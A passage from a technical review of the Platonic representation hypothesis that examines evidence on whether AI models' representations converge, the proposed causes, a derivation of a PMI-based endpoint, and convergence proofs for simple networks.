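| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |

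The old trend partly holds for newer models on HellaSwag and Wikitext, but it fails on the other four benchmarks. Koepke and colleagues point out that HellaSwag and Wikitext test skills close to text prediction, which language models are trained to do, and that recent models have little room left to improve on them. Huh and colleagues had plotted their main result against language modeling, so a defender can say that their actual claim has held up better than the broader one.

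#### What a negative value does and doesn't show

R-squared can be far below zero even when the trend has not reversed. Suppose three newer models of increasing skill have overlaps of 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15, and the old line predicts 0.16, 0.17 and 0.18. Overlap rises with skill as fast as before, but every prediction is 0.03 too high. The squared errors add up to 0.0027 and the squared distances from the average to 0.0002, so R-squared is 1 − 13.5, or −12.5. The value is so low partly because the three overlaps are close together, so their average is a very good guess for each of them.

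The evidence for a plateau therefore comes more from the plots than from these numbers. Koepke and colleagues report that some models beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original set, on the reasoning benchmarks but do not agree more with DINOv2 than Llama-3-70B does. Their overlap with DINOv2 seems to level off or even decline.

A failure was to be expected for GSM8K. In the 2024 results, math performance rose sharply only among models that were already well aligned. When alignment is plotted against math performance instead, it rises early and then plateaus, so a straight line overestimates alignment for models that are very good at math. The line already fit the original models poorly, with an R-squared of 0.34.

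#### Checks on the result

One possible explanation is post-training. Base models learn only to predict text, but many recent models are trained further to follow instructions or reason at length, which might move their representations away from those of vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 25 newer base models and 20 post-trained ones separately. The old trend line didn't fit either group on any of the six benchmarks, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

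Splitting the models into groups also weakens the two positive results, HellaSwag and Wikitext. Within each group, the line does worse than the average on both, though it does better when the models are pooled. This can happen if the line captures a difference between the groups but not the differences inside them. The groups also contain 45 models in total, not 36, so the columns do not describe exactly the same sets. Either way, the evidence that the trend continues for language modeling is weaker than it appears from the scores of 0.30 and 0.49, and it disappears when CKA or RSA replaces neighbor overlap.

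Balestriero and LeCun's scores make it possible to follow size within a single family, which avoids comparing models from different developers. With the second-smallest DINOv2, the Qwen2.5 models scored as follows:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.128 | 0.154 |

They also estimated how much such scores depend on which pairs are in the sample. For several other pairs of text models, the 95% interval for the difference between two scores was about ±0.015. By this measure, the models from 3 to 32 billion parameters are indistinguishable, so alignment appears to level off in that range, but the 72-billion-parameter model probably does score higher. In the Llama 3 family, by contrast, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the score only from 0.145 to 0.151. Balestriero and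 LeCun conclude that alignment grows little beyond a few billion parameters. This is a fair summary, though the 72-billion-parameter model's score is a reason to doubt that alignment has reached a limit.

#### Captions and the vision side

Herbst and colleagues suspected that the captions were the problem. They tested whether the overlap of 21 old and new language models with DINOv3 correlates with their MMLU scores. The correlation was 0.46 on WIT and a statistically insignificant 0.26 on CC3M, a set with short machine-written captions. On DOCCI, which has carefully detailed captions written by people, it was 0.66, and still 0.59 after a language model had shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. The researchers conclude that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough.

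This doesn't contradict the failed predictions of Koepke and colleagues. A correlation measures only whether better models tend to have higher overlap, not whether they lie on a line fitted to earlier models. With DOCCI, overlap also correlated with ARC scores (0.73), but not significantly with GSM8K scores. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC draw on knowledge about the world that images also convey, and that mathematical reasoning depends on it less.

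Clean captions do not always produce a clear trend with model size. Balestriero and LeCun also used 5,000 photographs from COCO with concise captions written by people. Overlap was 0.100 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.108 for the largest, with almost no trend in between. The comparison with DOCCI is not exact, because ten neighbors out of 5,000 is a stricter test than ten out of 1,024. COCO's captions are also much less detailed than DOCCI's originals, although the shortened DOCCI captions still showed the trend.

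Koepke and colleagues also acknowledge that holding the vision side fixed limits their result. They found the same leveling off with all four sizes of DINOv2 they used. But if DINOv2 captures only part of what is in an image, better language models can increase agreement with it only up to a point. In Balestriero and LeCun's scores, Mistral-7B's overlap with DINOv2 rises from 0.126 for the smallest version to 0.157 for the second-largest, and is no higher for the largest. The hypothesis predicts that agreement grows as both kinds of model improve, and Koepke and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

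## Three proposed causes: task generality, model capacity and simplicity bias

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why models may be becoming more alike, each tied to a part of training. A training algorithm searches the functions a network can compute for one that makes few errors on the training data, often with an added penalty on complicated solutions. The proposed causes are the growing number of tasks models are trained on, the growing range of functions they can compute, and a bias toward simple functions.

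According to the argument from task generality, every task and training example constrains a model's representation, so fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. Models are learning more and more tasks, so independently trained models are more likely to arrive at similar representations. Cao and Yamins had earlier used the name "contravariance principle" for the idea that harder goals have fewer solutions. Huh and colleagues regard next-word prediction as many tasks in one. They add that the remaining solutions also generalize better, so with enough data a model should capture the statistics of the world and not just those of its training set. Specialized systems are an exception, since shortcuts that have little to do with reality may serve them better.

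The argument from capacity assumes that a best representation exists for the usual training goals. Two small networks may be unable to compute it and may settle on different approximations. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best representation or come close to it. Given enough data and good optimization, they should therefore converge on it, even if their designs differ. If their training goals differ, the argument also depends on those goals having similar optima.

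A network with a billion parameters can produce the same answers in many more ways than one with a million, so size alone might make models less alike. The simplicity bias hypothesis offers a reason they should still converge. It holds that networks favor simple fits to their data and that larger networks favor them more strongly, which would leave larger models with a smaller set of solutions. Developers create some of this preference deliberately, for instance through weight decay, which penalizes large weights, the parameters that set the strength of a network's connections. But Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks favor simple solutions even without such a penalty.

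### What the tasks leave open

A linear example shows how much tasks can constrain a representation. Suppose every input is a list of 10 numbers, and each task asks for one weighted sum of them, which depends on a single direction in a 10-dimensional space. With three independent tasks, a representation has to keep three directions and may drop the other seven, so two networks that learn different sets of three tasks could have no directions in common. With 10 independent tasks, a representation has to keep all 10. So far, this agrees with the contravariance principle.

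But the ten tasks still do not determine the representation. Call it *h*(*x*), and let the matrix *A* compute the ten answers from it. For any invertible matrix *V*,

$$A\,h(x) = (A V^{-1})\,(V h(x))$$

If a network remixes its features with *V* and undoes the remixing when it computes the answers, its accuracy stays the same, but the distances between inputs generally change. For example, three inputs might differ in only two features, with the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbor of (0, 0) is (1, 0). If *V* multiplies the first feature by 10, that neighbor moves to (10, 0), and (0, 2) becomes the nearest. Adding more tasks of this kind wouldn't rule out either representation, because a network can compute any weighted sum of the inputs from either one.

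Tasks therefore determine what a representation encodes but not its geometry, and neighbor overlap, CKA and RSA all compare geometry. Some other factor must determine which geometry a model learns among those that encode the same information. A simplicity pressure can do this, and *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that weight decay does in a simple linear network.

Much larger models have the same freedom as the example above. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a family of models that includes ordinary image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. If two of these models give identical probabilities for every input, and their representations are varied enough to use every available dimension, then their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

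Nearly identical probabilities are an even weaker guarantee of similar representations. In these models, each possible answer has its own vector, and the answer whose vector best matches the input's representation gets the highest probability. Nielsen and colleagues made a second version of one model by shuffling its answer vectors and moving each input's representation along with its answer. When the vectors are long, the right answer gets almost all the probability in both versions, wherever the wrong answers' vectors are. As they lengthened the vectors, the divergence between the two versions' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a measure of linear agreement between the representations never rose above 0.001.

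Similarly, in one trained network, images of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, while in another they lay between those of cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test error, but their predictions differed considerably. Both represented each image with only two numbers.

### Hard tasks and spare units

Cao and Yamins had in mind networks of a fixed size. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems, and their strongest results hold for minimal networks, which have no redundant units (artificial neurons). They measure the difficulty of a task at a given layer by *m*, the smallest number of units whose nonlinear response a network needs there to solve it. Suppose that two networks solve the task and that a linear map takes one network's representation to the other's at two adjacent layers. Then, under some technical conditions,

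$$\text{share of matching units} \ge \frac{m}{d}$$

where *d* is the number of units in the layer and matching units respond identically up to a rescaling. For minimal networks they also prove that agreement at the final layer spreads backward through the earlier ones, with rare exceptions.

If a task needs 90 of a layer's 100 units, at least 90% of them must match. If the layer has 1,000 units, the same task guarantees a match for only 9%. The theorem supports the argument from task generality only if tasks get harder about as fast as networks grow. Larger models do take on harder tasks, but nobody knows how close they are to the minimum size those tasks require.

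Even if every unit has a match, CKA and RSA can be low, because one network may contain several copies of a unit that appears only once in the other. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out how much the representation in a network with one hidden layer can change while the output stays the same. Copying a unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the two copies preserves the output, but the feature then counts twice in every inner product. Adding a unit with an outgoing weight of zero also changes the representation without affecting the output.

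Theiss and colleagues proved that for a fixed function, the range of possible RSA scores against any given reference grows with the network's width until it reaches a limit. When there are few test inputs compared with the number of input dimensions, the range extends from almost −1 to almost 1. They conclude that contravariance cannot by itself explain shared representations if models grow along with their tasks. The result also counts against the capacity argument, because wider networks allow a wider range of scores. But the proof covers all networks that compute the function, including unusual ones that training may never find. When they kept only the networks with the smallest weights, a single geometry remained under fairly general conditions, and each feature counted in proportion to its contribution to the output.

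### One optimum and one kind of simplicity

The capacity argument works only if there is a single best representation, but in the 10-dimension example infinitely many tie for best. A larger network may find one of them more reliably, but it is no more likely to find the same one as another network. Different training goals can also prevent full convergence, even when each has a unique optimum. *From Plato to Aristotle* analyzes two contrastive training goals in an idealized setting. With enough data, the two resulting models rank all distances in the same order, so their neighbor overlap is perfect. But they disagree about the relative sizes of the distances, so their CKA stays below 1 no matter how much data they get.

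The simplicity bias explanation depends on the same functions being simple for different architectures, and there is no general reason they should be. A convolutional network can detect an edge anywhere in an image with one small filter, because it applies the same filter at every position. A network that connects every pixel to every unit needs separate weights for each position, so a penalty on weights is larger for the same detector.

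"Simple" can also have more than one meaning within a single design. Suppose a network multiplies a feature by *s* and divides by *s* again when it uses the feature. The output is the same for every *s*, so the simplicity pressure has to pick one. Let *b* be the strength with which the feature affects the output, and *F* the feature's overall size across the test inputs. Theiss and colleagues consider a penalty on weights and a penalty on activity, which in this case come to

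$$s^2 + \frac{b^2}{s^2} \quad\text{(weights)}, \qquad s^2F^2 + \frac{b^2}{s^2} \quad\text{(activity)}$$

The weight penalty is smallest at *s*² = *b* and the activity penalty at *s*² = *b*/*F*, so the activity penalty scales down highly active features. Two networks with different penalties could therefore each be as simple as possible by their own measure and still differ in which inputs they place close together. The simplicity argument requires networks to share a measure of simplicity as well as a preference for simplicity.

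### Experiments that change one thing at a time

Smaller experiments can separate the three causes, but the 2024 comparisons can't, because their models differ in size, data and training all at once.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested task generality in a world made of 5,075 real cities. Transformers of the same design were trained only on code numbers for cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities, and not on coordinates. Models that learned a single task mostly did it accurately, and a linear readout could recover the coordinates from most of them. But their geometries differed. Learning distances produced thread-like shapes, while learning angles produced a two-dimensional surface. Much as in the linear example, the models held the same content in different arrangements.

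Park then compared models that had no task in common. Their average CKA rose when each had learned two or three tasks instead of one, and leveled off at about 0.85 in most of the layers examined. This is good evidence for the argument from task generality. It is somewhat better than the linear example would suggest, because the geometry converged as well. Presumably the shared design and training algorithm favored similar geometries once the tasks had narrowed the options. Nonlinear tasks may also constrain geometry more than weighted sums do.

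*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) varied both the number of tasks and the strength of weight decay. Solutions took about five to eight directions to describe in networks trained on two tasks and about four to six in networks trained on three, and stronger weight decay reduced the number of directions in both cases. These results support the arguments from task generality and simplicity only indirectly, because two networks can each use few directions without using the same ones.

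Testing the capacity explanation is harder because, as Gröger and colleagues point out, greater width or depth can by itself inflate similarity scores. Nielsen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by varying the width of the inner layers from 16 to 256 units while keeping the representation they compared two-dimensional. They trained 20 networks of each width to classify points in a plane by direction, and kept those that were more than 90% accurate. The wider networks had more similar representations, and the similarity varied less from pair to pair. The capacity and simplicity arguments both predict this result, so it doesn't support one over the other.

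The largest study, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024), is relevant to all three arguments. It used 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward. One of the four tasks was tracking position from speed and direction. For each setting, Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks from different starting values and stopped training at about the same error. They made tasks harder mainly by adding input and output channels. When they varied width, they held constant how strongly training reshapes a network's features, because very wide networks can otherwise solve a task with their random initial features. They also added penalties that favor sparse weights or weights with few independent patterns.

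| Change | Dynamics (how states evolve) | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike |
| Wider network | more alike | more alike |
| Stronger simplicity penalty | more alike | more alike |

All three changes made the networks' dynamics more alike, as the three arguments predict. Harder tasks also spread the weights further apart, so whether a hard task has "fewer solutions" depends on whether a solution means a set of weights or a pattern of dynamics. Huang and colleagues also compared the networks' representations, using a score called SVCCA, and found that the same factors did not constrain them in the same way. The best-controlled evidence for the three arguments together is therefore about how a network's state changes over time, whereas the Platonic hypothesis is about how similarly a network represents different inputs.

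None of these experiments tests whether larger networks have a stronger bias toward simplicity. Huang and colleagues set the strength of the penalty themselves, so their results show what such a bias would do if it existed. The simplicity argument looks the most necessary of the three, because neither task generality nor capacity determines the geometry, but its claim about size has the least direct support.

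### Shared hardware and shared ambitions

Huh and colleagues also name two causes of convergence that have nothing to do with finding a model of reality. One is what Hooker called the "hardware lottery" in 2021, in which a design may succeed because it suits the available computing hardware. If most developers choose transformers because their chips run them efficiently, their models could be alike just because they share a design.

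Models could also converge because of researchers' preferences. Many researchers aim, openly or not, to build systems that reason and perform like people, and they are likely to keep the designs that come closest. This could lead models to human-like representations even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

The controlled experiments can't rule out either explanation, since each compared networks of essentially one design. Park acknowledges that a full test of the hypothesis would have to show convergence across architectures. A stronger test would train designs that suit neither current hardware nor current taste on the same broad data until they perform as well as standard models. If the three arguments are right, these models should represent the world much as standard models do. Their representations should remain different if hardware and taste are responsible for the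 convergence.

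## The proposed endpoint: similarity equal to pointwise mutual information

The three proposed causes might bring models closer together, but they don't specify which representation the models would converge on. Huh and colleagues describe a simplified world in which they can calculate this endpoint. Certain models in that world learn representations in which the inner product for two inputs equals the inputs' pointwise mutual information (PMI), up to a constant. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would if they were independent. Huh and colleagues offer this PMI-based representation as one candidate for the shared representation and note that other assumptions about the world could lead to others.

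### The derivation

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" models the world as a sequence of discrete events, such as the state of the world at one moment, drawn from an unknown probability distribution. As in the analogy with Plato's cave, images and texts are observations of the same events, but the model assumes that each event has its own image and its own text, so no information is lost.

Two observations co-occur if they fall within a fixed time window of each other. The probability of drawing the pair *a* and *b* from within the window is

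$$P_{\text{co}}(a,b) \propto \sum_{|t-t'| \le T_{\text{window}}} P(X_t = a,\; X_{t'} = b)$$

where *X* is the observation at a given time. The order of the two makes no difference. *P*(*a*) is the overall probability of *a*, which is the sum of *P*co(*a*, *b*) over all *b*.

A contrastive learner receives pairs of images. Positive pairs come from within the window, and negative pairs consist of two images drawn independently from the whole sequence. The learner has to tell the two kinds apart using only the inner product of the two representations, which serves as its estimate of the log odds that the pair is positive. If a share *p* of the training pairs is positive, Bayes' rule gives the correct log odds:

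$$\log \frac{P(\text{pos} \mid a,b)}{P(\text{neg} \mid a,b)} = \log \frac{P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term on the right is the PMI of *a* and *b*, and the second is the same for every pair. A learner that reaches the optimum therefore has inner products equal to PMI plus a constant.

Many contrastive learners use a different loss, InfoNCE, in which the model picks an image's true partner from a group of random ones. Adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change the choice, so the optimum is PMI plus a term that could depend on the image being matched. But swapping the two images changes neither PMI nor the inner product, so this term must also be a constant. InfoNCE also has a temperature setting, which multiplies the inner products by a fixed factor. *From Plato to Aristotle* confirms that this only rescales the distances, which leaves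 neighbor overlap and CKA unchanged.

The last step brings in text. Because observation is one-to-one, image *a* appears exactly when event *a* happens, and so does text *a*. Images, texts and events therefore have the same co-occurrence probabilities and the same PMI:

$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)\rangle - c_X = \text{PMI}(z_a, z_b) = \langle f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)\rangle - c_Y$$

Here *x* is the image of an event *z*, *y* is its text, and *c* is the constant for each model. Neither model needs data from the other modality.

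In this argument, the optimal inner products depend only on which events occur near each other, not on what the images look like. Replacing every image with an arbitrary code number would not change the inner products.

### A world with two events

Suppose there are only two events, *a* and *b*, each making up half of the sequence. If two draws were independent, each ordered pair would have a probability of 0.25.

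| Pair | Co-occurrence probability | PMI | PMI + ln 1.25 | Product of representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *a* | 0.4 | ln 1.6 = 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.83 × 0.83 |
| *b*, *b* | 0.4 | ln 1.6 = 0.47 | 0.69 | (−0.83) × (−0.83) |
| *a*, *b* | 0.1 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 | −0.69 | 0.83 × (−0.83) |
| *b*, *a* | 0.1 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 | −0.69 | (−0.83) × 0.83 |

If we assign +0.83 to *a* and −0.83 to *b*, multiplying the numbers for each pair reproduces the fourth column exactly. The co-occurrence probabilities can also be recovered from these two numbers. Exponentiating the products gives 2 for same pairs and 0.5 for mixed pairs, and only the probabilities in the table have those proportions to chance.

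No representation could reproduce the PMI column itself. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, so both vectors would have a squared length of 0.47. The inner product of two such vectors is at least −0.47, its value when they point in opposite directions, but the mixed pairs require −0.92. Adding a constant *C* to every entry raises the squared lengths to 0.47 + *C* and the mixed product to −0.92 + *C*. Vectors with these inner products exist when 0.47 + *C* is at least 0.92 − *C*, so the smallest constant that works is 0.22, or ln 1.25.

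The constant *C* has no effect on distances. The squared distance between *a* and *b* is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product, so *C* is added twice and subtracted twice. The squared distance here is 2.77 for any *C* that works. The constant does affect angles, so in a world with more events it could change which neighbors are nearest once every vector is scaled to length 1, as they are in the Wikipedia experiment.

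With InfoNCE, training can settle on any constant that allows an exact fit. With the first loss, the constant is log *p*/(1 − *p*), so an exact fit in the two-event world requires at least five positive pairs for every four negative ones. Developers commonly use more negative pairs than positive ones, which makes the constant negative, so the learner can only approximate its target.

#### The smoothness condition

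In some worlds, no constant helps. If *a* and *b* usually alternate, the pairs *aa* and *bb* might each have a probability of 0.1, and *ab* and *ba* 0.4 each. The squared distance between *a* and *b* would then have to be −2.77, which is impossible. Adding a constant wouldn't change this, because it cancels out of the squared distance as before.

Huh and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the world is smooth enough. In their sufficient condition, different events never co-occur more often than chance would produce. Let *ρ* be the lowest ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence among pairs of different events, and *δ* the width of the range that contains their PMI values. With *N* events, a suitable constant exists if every event *z* satisfies

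$$\frac{P_{\text{co}}(z \mid z)}{P(z)} \ge e^{N\delta}\rho$$

The left side is how much more often than chance an event recurs near itself. In the two-event example, this is 1.6, *δ* is 0 because there is only one kind of mixed pair, and *ρ* is 0.4, so the condition holds. A high sampling rate also helps meet the condition, since a camera that takes many frames per second records almost the same scene repeatedly.

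The condition is very strict for larger worlds. If there are 1,000 equally common events, and different events co-occur about half as often as chance, then each event recurs near itself about 500 times as often as chance, and *δ* can be at most about 0.007. A tiger could then appear near a lion at most 0.7% more often than near an equally common locomotive, which leaves a model almost nothing to learn about how different things are related.

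The condition is sufficient for an exact representation but not necessary. One also exists, for example, when PMI, apart from a constant, decays exponentially with the distance between events along a line. Huh and colleagues call their condition somewhat strict and note that convergence doesn't require an exact representation.

### Colors in pixels and in words

To test this on real data, Huh and colleagues compared the arrangement of colors in images and in language. They adapted the language part from *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), which compared language models' color terms with CIELAB, a color space in which distances correspond to the differences people perceive.

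For images, they sampled 300,000 pixel colors from CIFAR-10, in pairs at most 4 pixels apart. They sorted the colors into bins and treated the bins as arbitrary labels, so that two colors would not count as similar just because their values were close. They then computed the PMI of each pair of colors from their counts.

For language, Huh and colleagues used 20 color words from a survey in which 51 people named 330 color chips. A word's position in CIELAB was the average position of the chips that people had given that name. They put each word into three short sentences and averaged each model's representations of them. The models were RoBERTa, which learns to fill in missing words, and SimCSE, a contrastively trained model based on RoBERTa.

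They converted each set of dissimilarities into a three-dimensional arrangement by multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. They kept the best of 1,000 fits, then rotated, shifted, resized and, if necessary, mirrored it to line up with CIELAB. All three arrangements look roughly like the human one.

Huh and colleagues judged this match by eye from side-by-side plots, and reported no score or comparison with random arrangements. Still, the alignment has only seven adjustable numbers and a choice of mirror image to fit the 60 coordinates of the 20 points, so it could not make just any arrangement match. The earlier study mapped language representations to CIELAB with a linear regression. Huh and colleagues avoided this because a regression distorts distances and can easily overfit 20 words.

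The result fits the theory but doesn't test the central equation, because nobody checked whether a network's inner products equal the PMI of its inputs. The comparison used PMI but no neural network for images, and neural networks but no measurement of PMI for language.

### Where the assumptions fail

Agreement between modalities requires the same co-occurrence window for both. In practice, an image model often treats two crops as co-occurring if they come from the same photograph, while a text model may require two words to appear within a few places of each other. Different windows give different PMI values, and with many events they could also give different neighbors.

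In a finite training set, a crop may co-occur with only one partner. Its PMI with every other image is then minus infinity, which no inner product can equal. Networks still learn something useful from such data, presumably because they give similar representations to images that look similar. The derivation doesn't account for what images look like, so it can't explain this learning.

PMI also covers only pairs. Suppose coins come in groups of three, where the first two are fair flips and the third shows heads exactly when the first two differ. Any two of the coins are independent, so their PMI is zero, yet the first two together determine the third. A representation based on the PMI between individual coins would miss this rule. It would also miss the order of events, because PMI treats a match followed by a flame the same as a flame followed by a match. Huh and colleagues describe the kernel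 as representing certain pairwise statistics of the world, which contain less information than the full joint distribution in their definition of the hypothesis.

The restriction to discrete events probably matters less for the step from one modality to another. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) shows that any one-to-one change in how the data describe the world leaves the optimal scores the same up to a constant. The assumption that observations lose no information is a much larger idealization, as the Wikipedia captions show. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only under this assumption.

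#### Models trained on different data

The derivation also assumes that both models learn from the same world, with the same probabilities. Gupta and colleagues relax this assumption for CLIP and similar models. They treat each training set of images and captions as a filtered sample of one underlying distribution, where the probability of keeping a pair is a factor for the image times a factor for the caption. If the average image factor is the same for every caption, and the average caption factor is the same for every image, then two optimal models trained on differently filtered data have the same scores up to a constant.

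A filter on image resolution might meet this requirement, but a filter on content would not. Suppose that in the two-event world the first item of each pair is an image and the second is a caption, and a developer discards half of the captions that describe *b*. The PMI of matching pairs changes from ln 1.6 for both events to ln 1.33 for *a* and ln 2 for *b*, and no single constant accounts for both changes. The filter breaks the requirement because captions about *b* mostly accompany images of *b*. Many safety filters probably break it too, since violent captions tend to come with violent pictures.

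Gupta and colleagues also found that the similarities between images and texts are largely preserved across versions of CLIP. They point out that CLIP can only approximate PMI, because its scores are bounded and its vectors have a limited number of dimensions.

### Does it apply to next-token prediction?

Most of the language models in the evidence for the hypothesis learn by predicting the next token, which the derivation doesn't cover. PMI does appear in that task, but in a different place. A typical language model has a representation *h*(*c*) for the text so far, *c*, and a vector *w*(*v*) for each possible next token *v*. The inner product of the two is the token's score. At the optimum,

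$$\langle h(c), w(v)\rangle = \log p(v \mid c) + k(c) = \text{PMI}(c,v) + \log p(v) + k(c)$$

where *k*(*c*) is the same for all tokens. This is the PMI between a text and the token that follows it. The comparisons with vision models use the similarity between one caption and another, which this equation doesn't determine, just as the tasks in the earlier linear example didn't determine distances.

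A generative model's probabilities contain the information needed to calculate PMI. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) estimates PMI from a generative model and trains representations to match it. But a model's outputs can contain this information even if its inner products don't equal PMI.

#### Word embeddings

The connection is much firmer for word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on a proof that such models learn the strongest patterns in a table that approximates PMI:

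$$M(i,j) = \frac{P(i,j) - P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)\big)}$$

In the two-event example, its entries are 0.46 and −0.86, close to the PMI values of 0.47 and −0.92. Unlike PMI, it never goes below −2, so it stays finite for pairs of words that never co-occur.

Karkada and colleagues used this table to predict the geometry of learned representations. How often two months co-occur in text depends mostly on the time between them, and from this they derived that the months should lie on a circle. They also predicted that historical years should lie on an open curve, and they found both shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. For both months and years, the table's entries fall off roughly exponentially as the time between the two dates grows.

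They then deleted all co-occurrences between months from a table covering 25,000 words. The resulting 1,000-dimensional embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted entries. Many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", together carry enough information to fill the gap. This helps the Platonic hypothesis, because two bodies of text with different gaps could still lead to the same geometry. It also shows that a compressed representation can be closer to the underlying pattern than to the co-occurrences in its own training data.

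The proofs apply only to word embeddings, but a language model's representation of a word depends on context. "May" can be a month or a verb, and a fixed table of word pairs can't separate the two. In a language model, Karkada and colleagues found that the representations of the months formed a clearer circle from layer to layer when the prompt made the meaning of "May" clear. They leave a theory of such effects to future work.

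*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) also connects co-occurrence with geometry, finding that token vectors can capture similarities in meaning that come from the contexts in which words appear. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) follows the geometry of small, controlled examples during training and describes the semantic structure as transient. If that is also true of large models, geometry based on meaning could be a stage they pass through rather than their endpoint.

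### Other candidates for the endpoint

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, explain agreement between next-token predictors without PMI. They generated artificial languages from tree-shaped grammars. Two languages shared rules at the upper, more abstract levels of the tree but differed in their rules and symbols at the lower levels. The best possible predictor works up from the words to the hidden symbols, then back down to the next word. The shared symbols are therefore most prominent halfway through the computation.

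Transformers trained on these languages behaved the same way. Their representations of translated sentences were most similar in the middle layers, even when each model had learned only one of the languages, and similarity was higher when the languages shared more levels. This fits the results on Wikipedia captions, where Herbst and colleagues never found the highest overlap in the final layers. The PMI derivation, by contrast, applies to the layer whose inner products enter the loss, normally the last. The two theories also cover different models. Doshi and colleagues leave learners that compare pairs of representations, such as contrastive learners, to future work.

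*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes that models converge on a table of which objects have which attributes. Each object has only a few of the possible attributes, and its representation is roughly a weighted sum of those attributes' vectors. The number of attributes that two objects share then largely determines whether they are neighbors. As evidence, the paper reports that sparse features, only a few of which are active for each input, often agree more between vision and language models than the original representations do.

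The shared-attributes proposal and the PMI account make different predictions about distant items. Under the first, models may weight the same attributes differently, so they can share neighbors while disagreeing about larger distances. Under the PMI account, two learners at the optimum would agree on every distance, and their CKA would be 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that this is much stronger agreement than the neighbor overlap offered as evidence for it. The very weak trend that Huh and colleagues first saw with CKA is easier to reconcile with shared attributes than with PMI, unless today's models are still far from the optimum or their training goals have different optima.

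## Training conditions under which convergence can be proved

The PMI derivation shows what certain learners would represent at their optimum, but not whether ordinary training leads two networks to the same representation. Since 2025, researchers have proved for several simple models either that it does or that it can't. These models are much simpler than the networks in the Wikipedia experiment, so the assumptions behind each proof are as important as its conclusion.

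### A training algorithm that favors one solution

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study deep linear networks, in which every layer just multiplies its input by a matrix:

$$f(x) = M_{\text{out}}\, W_D \cdots W_1\, M_{\text{in}}\, x$$

Training adjusts the *W* matrices, while the two *M* matrices stay fixed and stand for the rest of a larger network. Two networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. Each also receives the data through its own invertible matrix *Z*, which stands for its modality. Both learn to predict the same labels, which are a linear function of the original data plus random noise.

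Ziyin and Chuang prove that, under these conditions, every hidden layer of one trained network is perfectly aligned with every hidden layer of the other. Any two such layers have kernels that are equal up to a constant factor, so their CKA is 1.

The result is surprising because one layer can remix its features and the next can undo the remixing, as in the earlier example with ten tasks. Infinitely many solutions therefore share the lowest possible error, and most of them disagree. What selects among them is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which changes the weights in small steps based on a few examples at a time. Because the steps have a finite size, the algorithm behaves roughly as if it were minimizing

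$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell\|^2$$

Here *ℓ* is the error on one example and *η* is the step size. The gradient, ∇*ℓ*, is the rate at which that error changes with each weight. Among solutions with equal error, training favors those with small gradients. Remixing the features changes the sizes of the gradients in two neighboring layers in opposite directions, and their total is smallest at a single balance point, up to rotation. In suitable coordinates, the equations for this point contain neither the fixed matrices nor *Z*, so they are the same for both networks.

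A small case makes this concrete. Suppose the data have two independent features of equal variance, and the labels are those features plus equal noise. A two-layer network receives the features multiplied by *z*₁ and *z*₂, keeps them separate, and represents them in its hidden layer with strengths *g*₁ and *g*₂. Among solutions with the lowest error, the gradient term is proportional to the first expression below, and the sum of squared weights equals the second:

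$$(z_1^2+z_2^2)\Big(\frac{1}{g_1^2}+\frac{1}{g_2^2}\Big)+2(g_1^2+g_2^2), \qquad \frac{g_1^2}{z_1^2}+\frac{g_2^2}{z_2^2}+\frac{1}{g_1^2}+\frac{1}{g_2^2}$$

The first expression is smallest when *g*₁ = *g*₂, whatever *z*₁ and *z*₂ are. A network that receives the second feature four times as strongly as the first therefore ends up with the same geometry as one that receives both equally. Weight decay penalizes the second expression, which is smallest when each *g* is the square root of its *z*. The network with unequal inputs would then represent the second feature twice as strongly as the first, and the two networks' geometries would differ.

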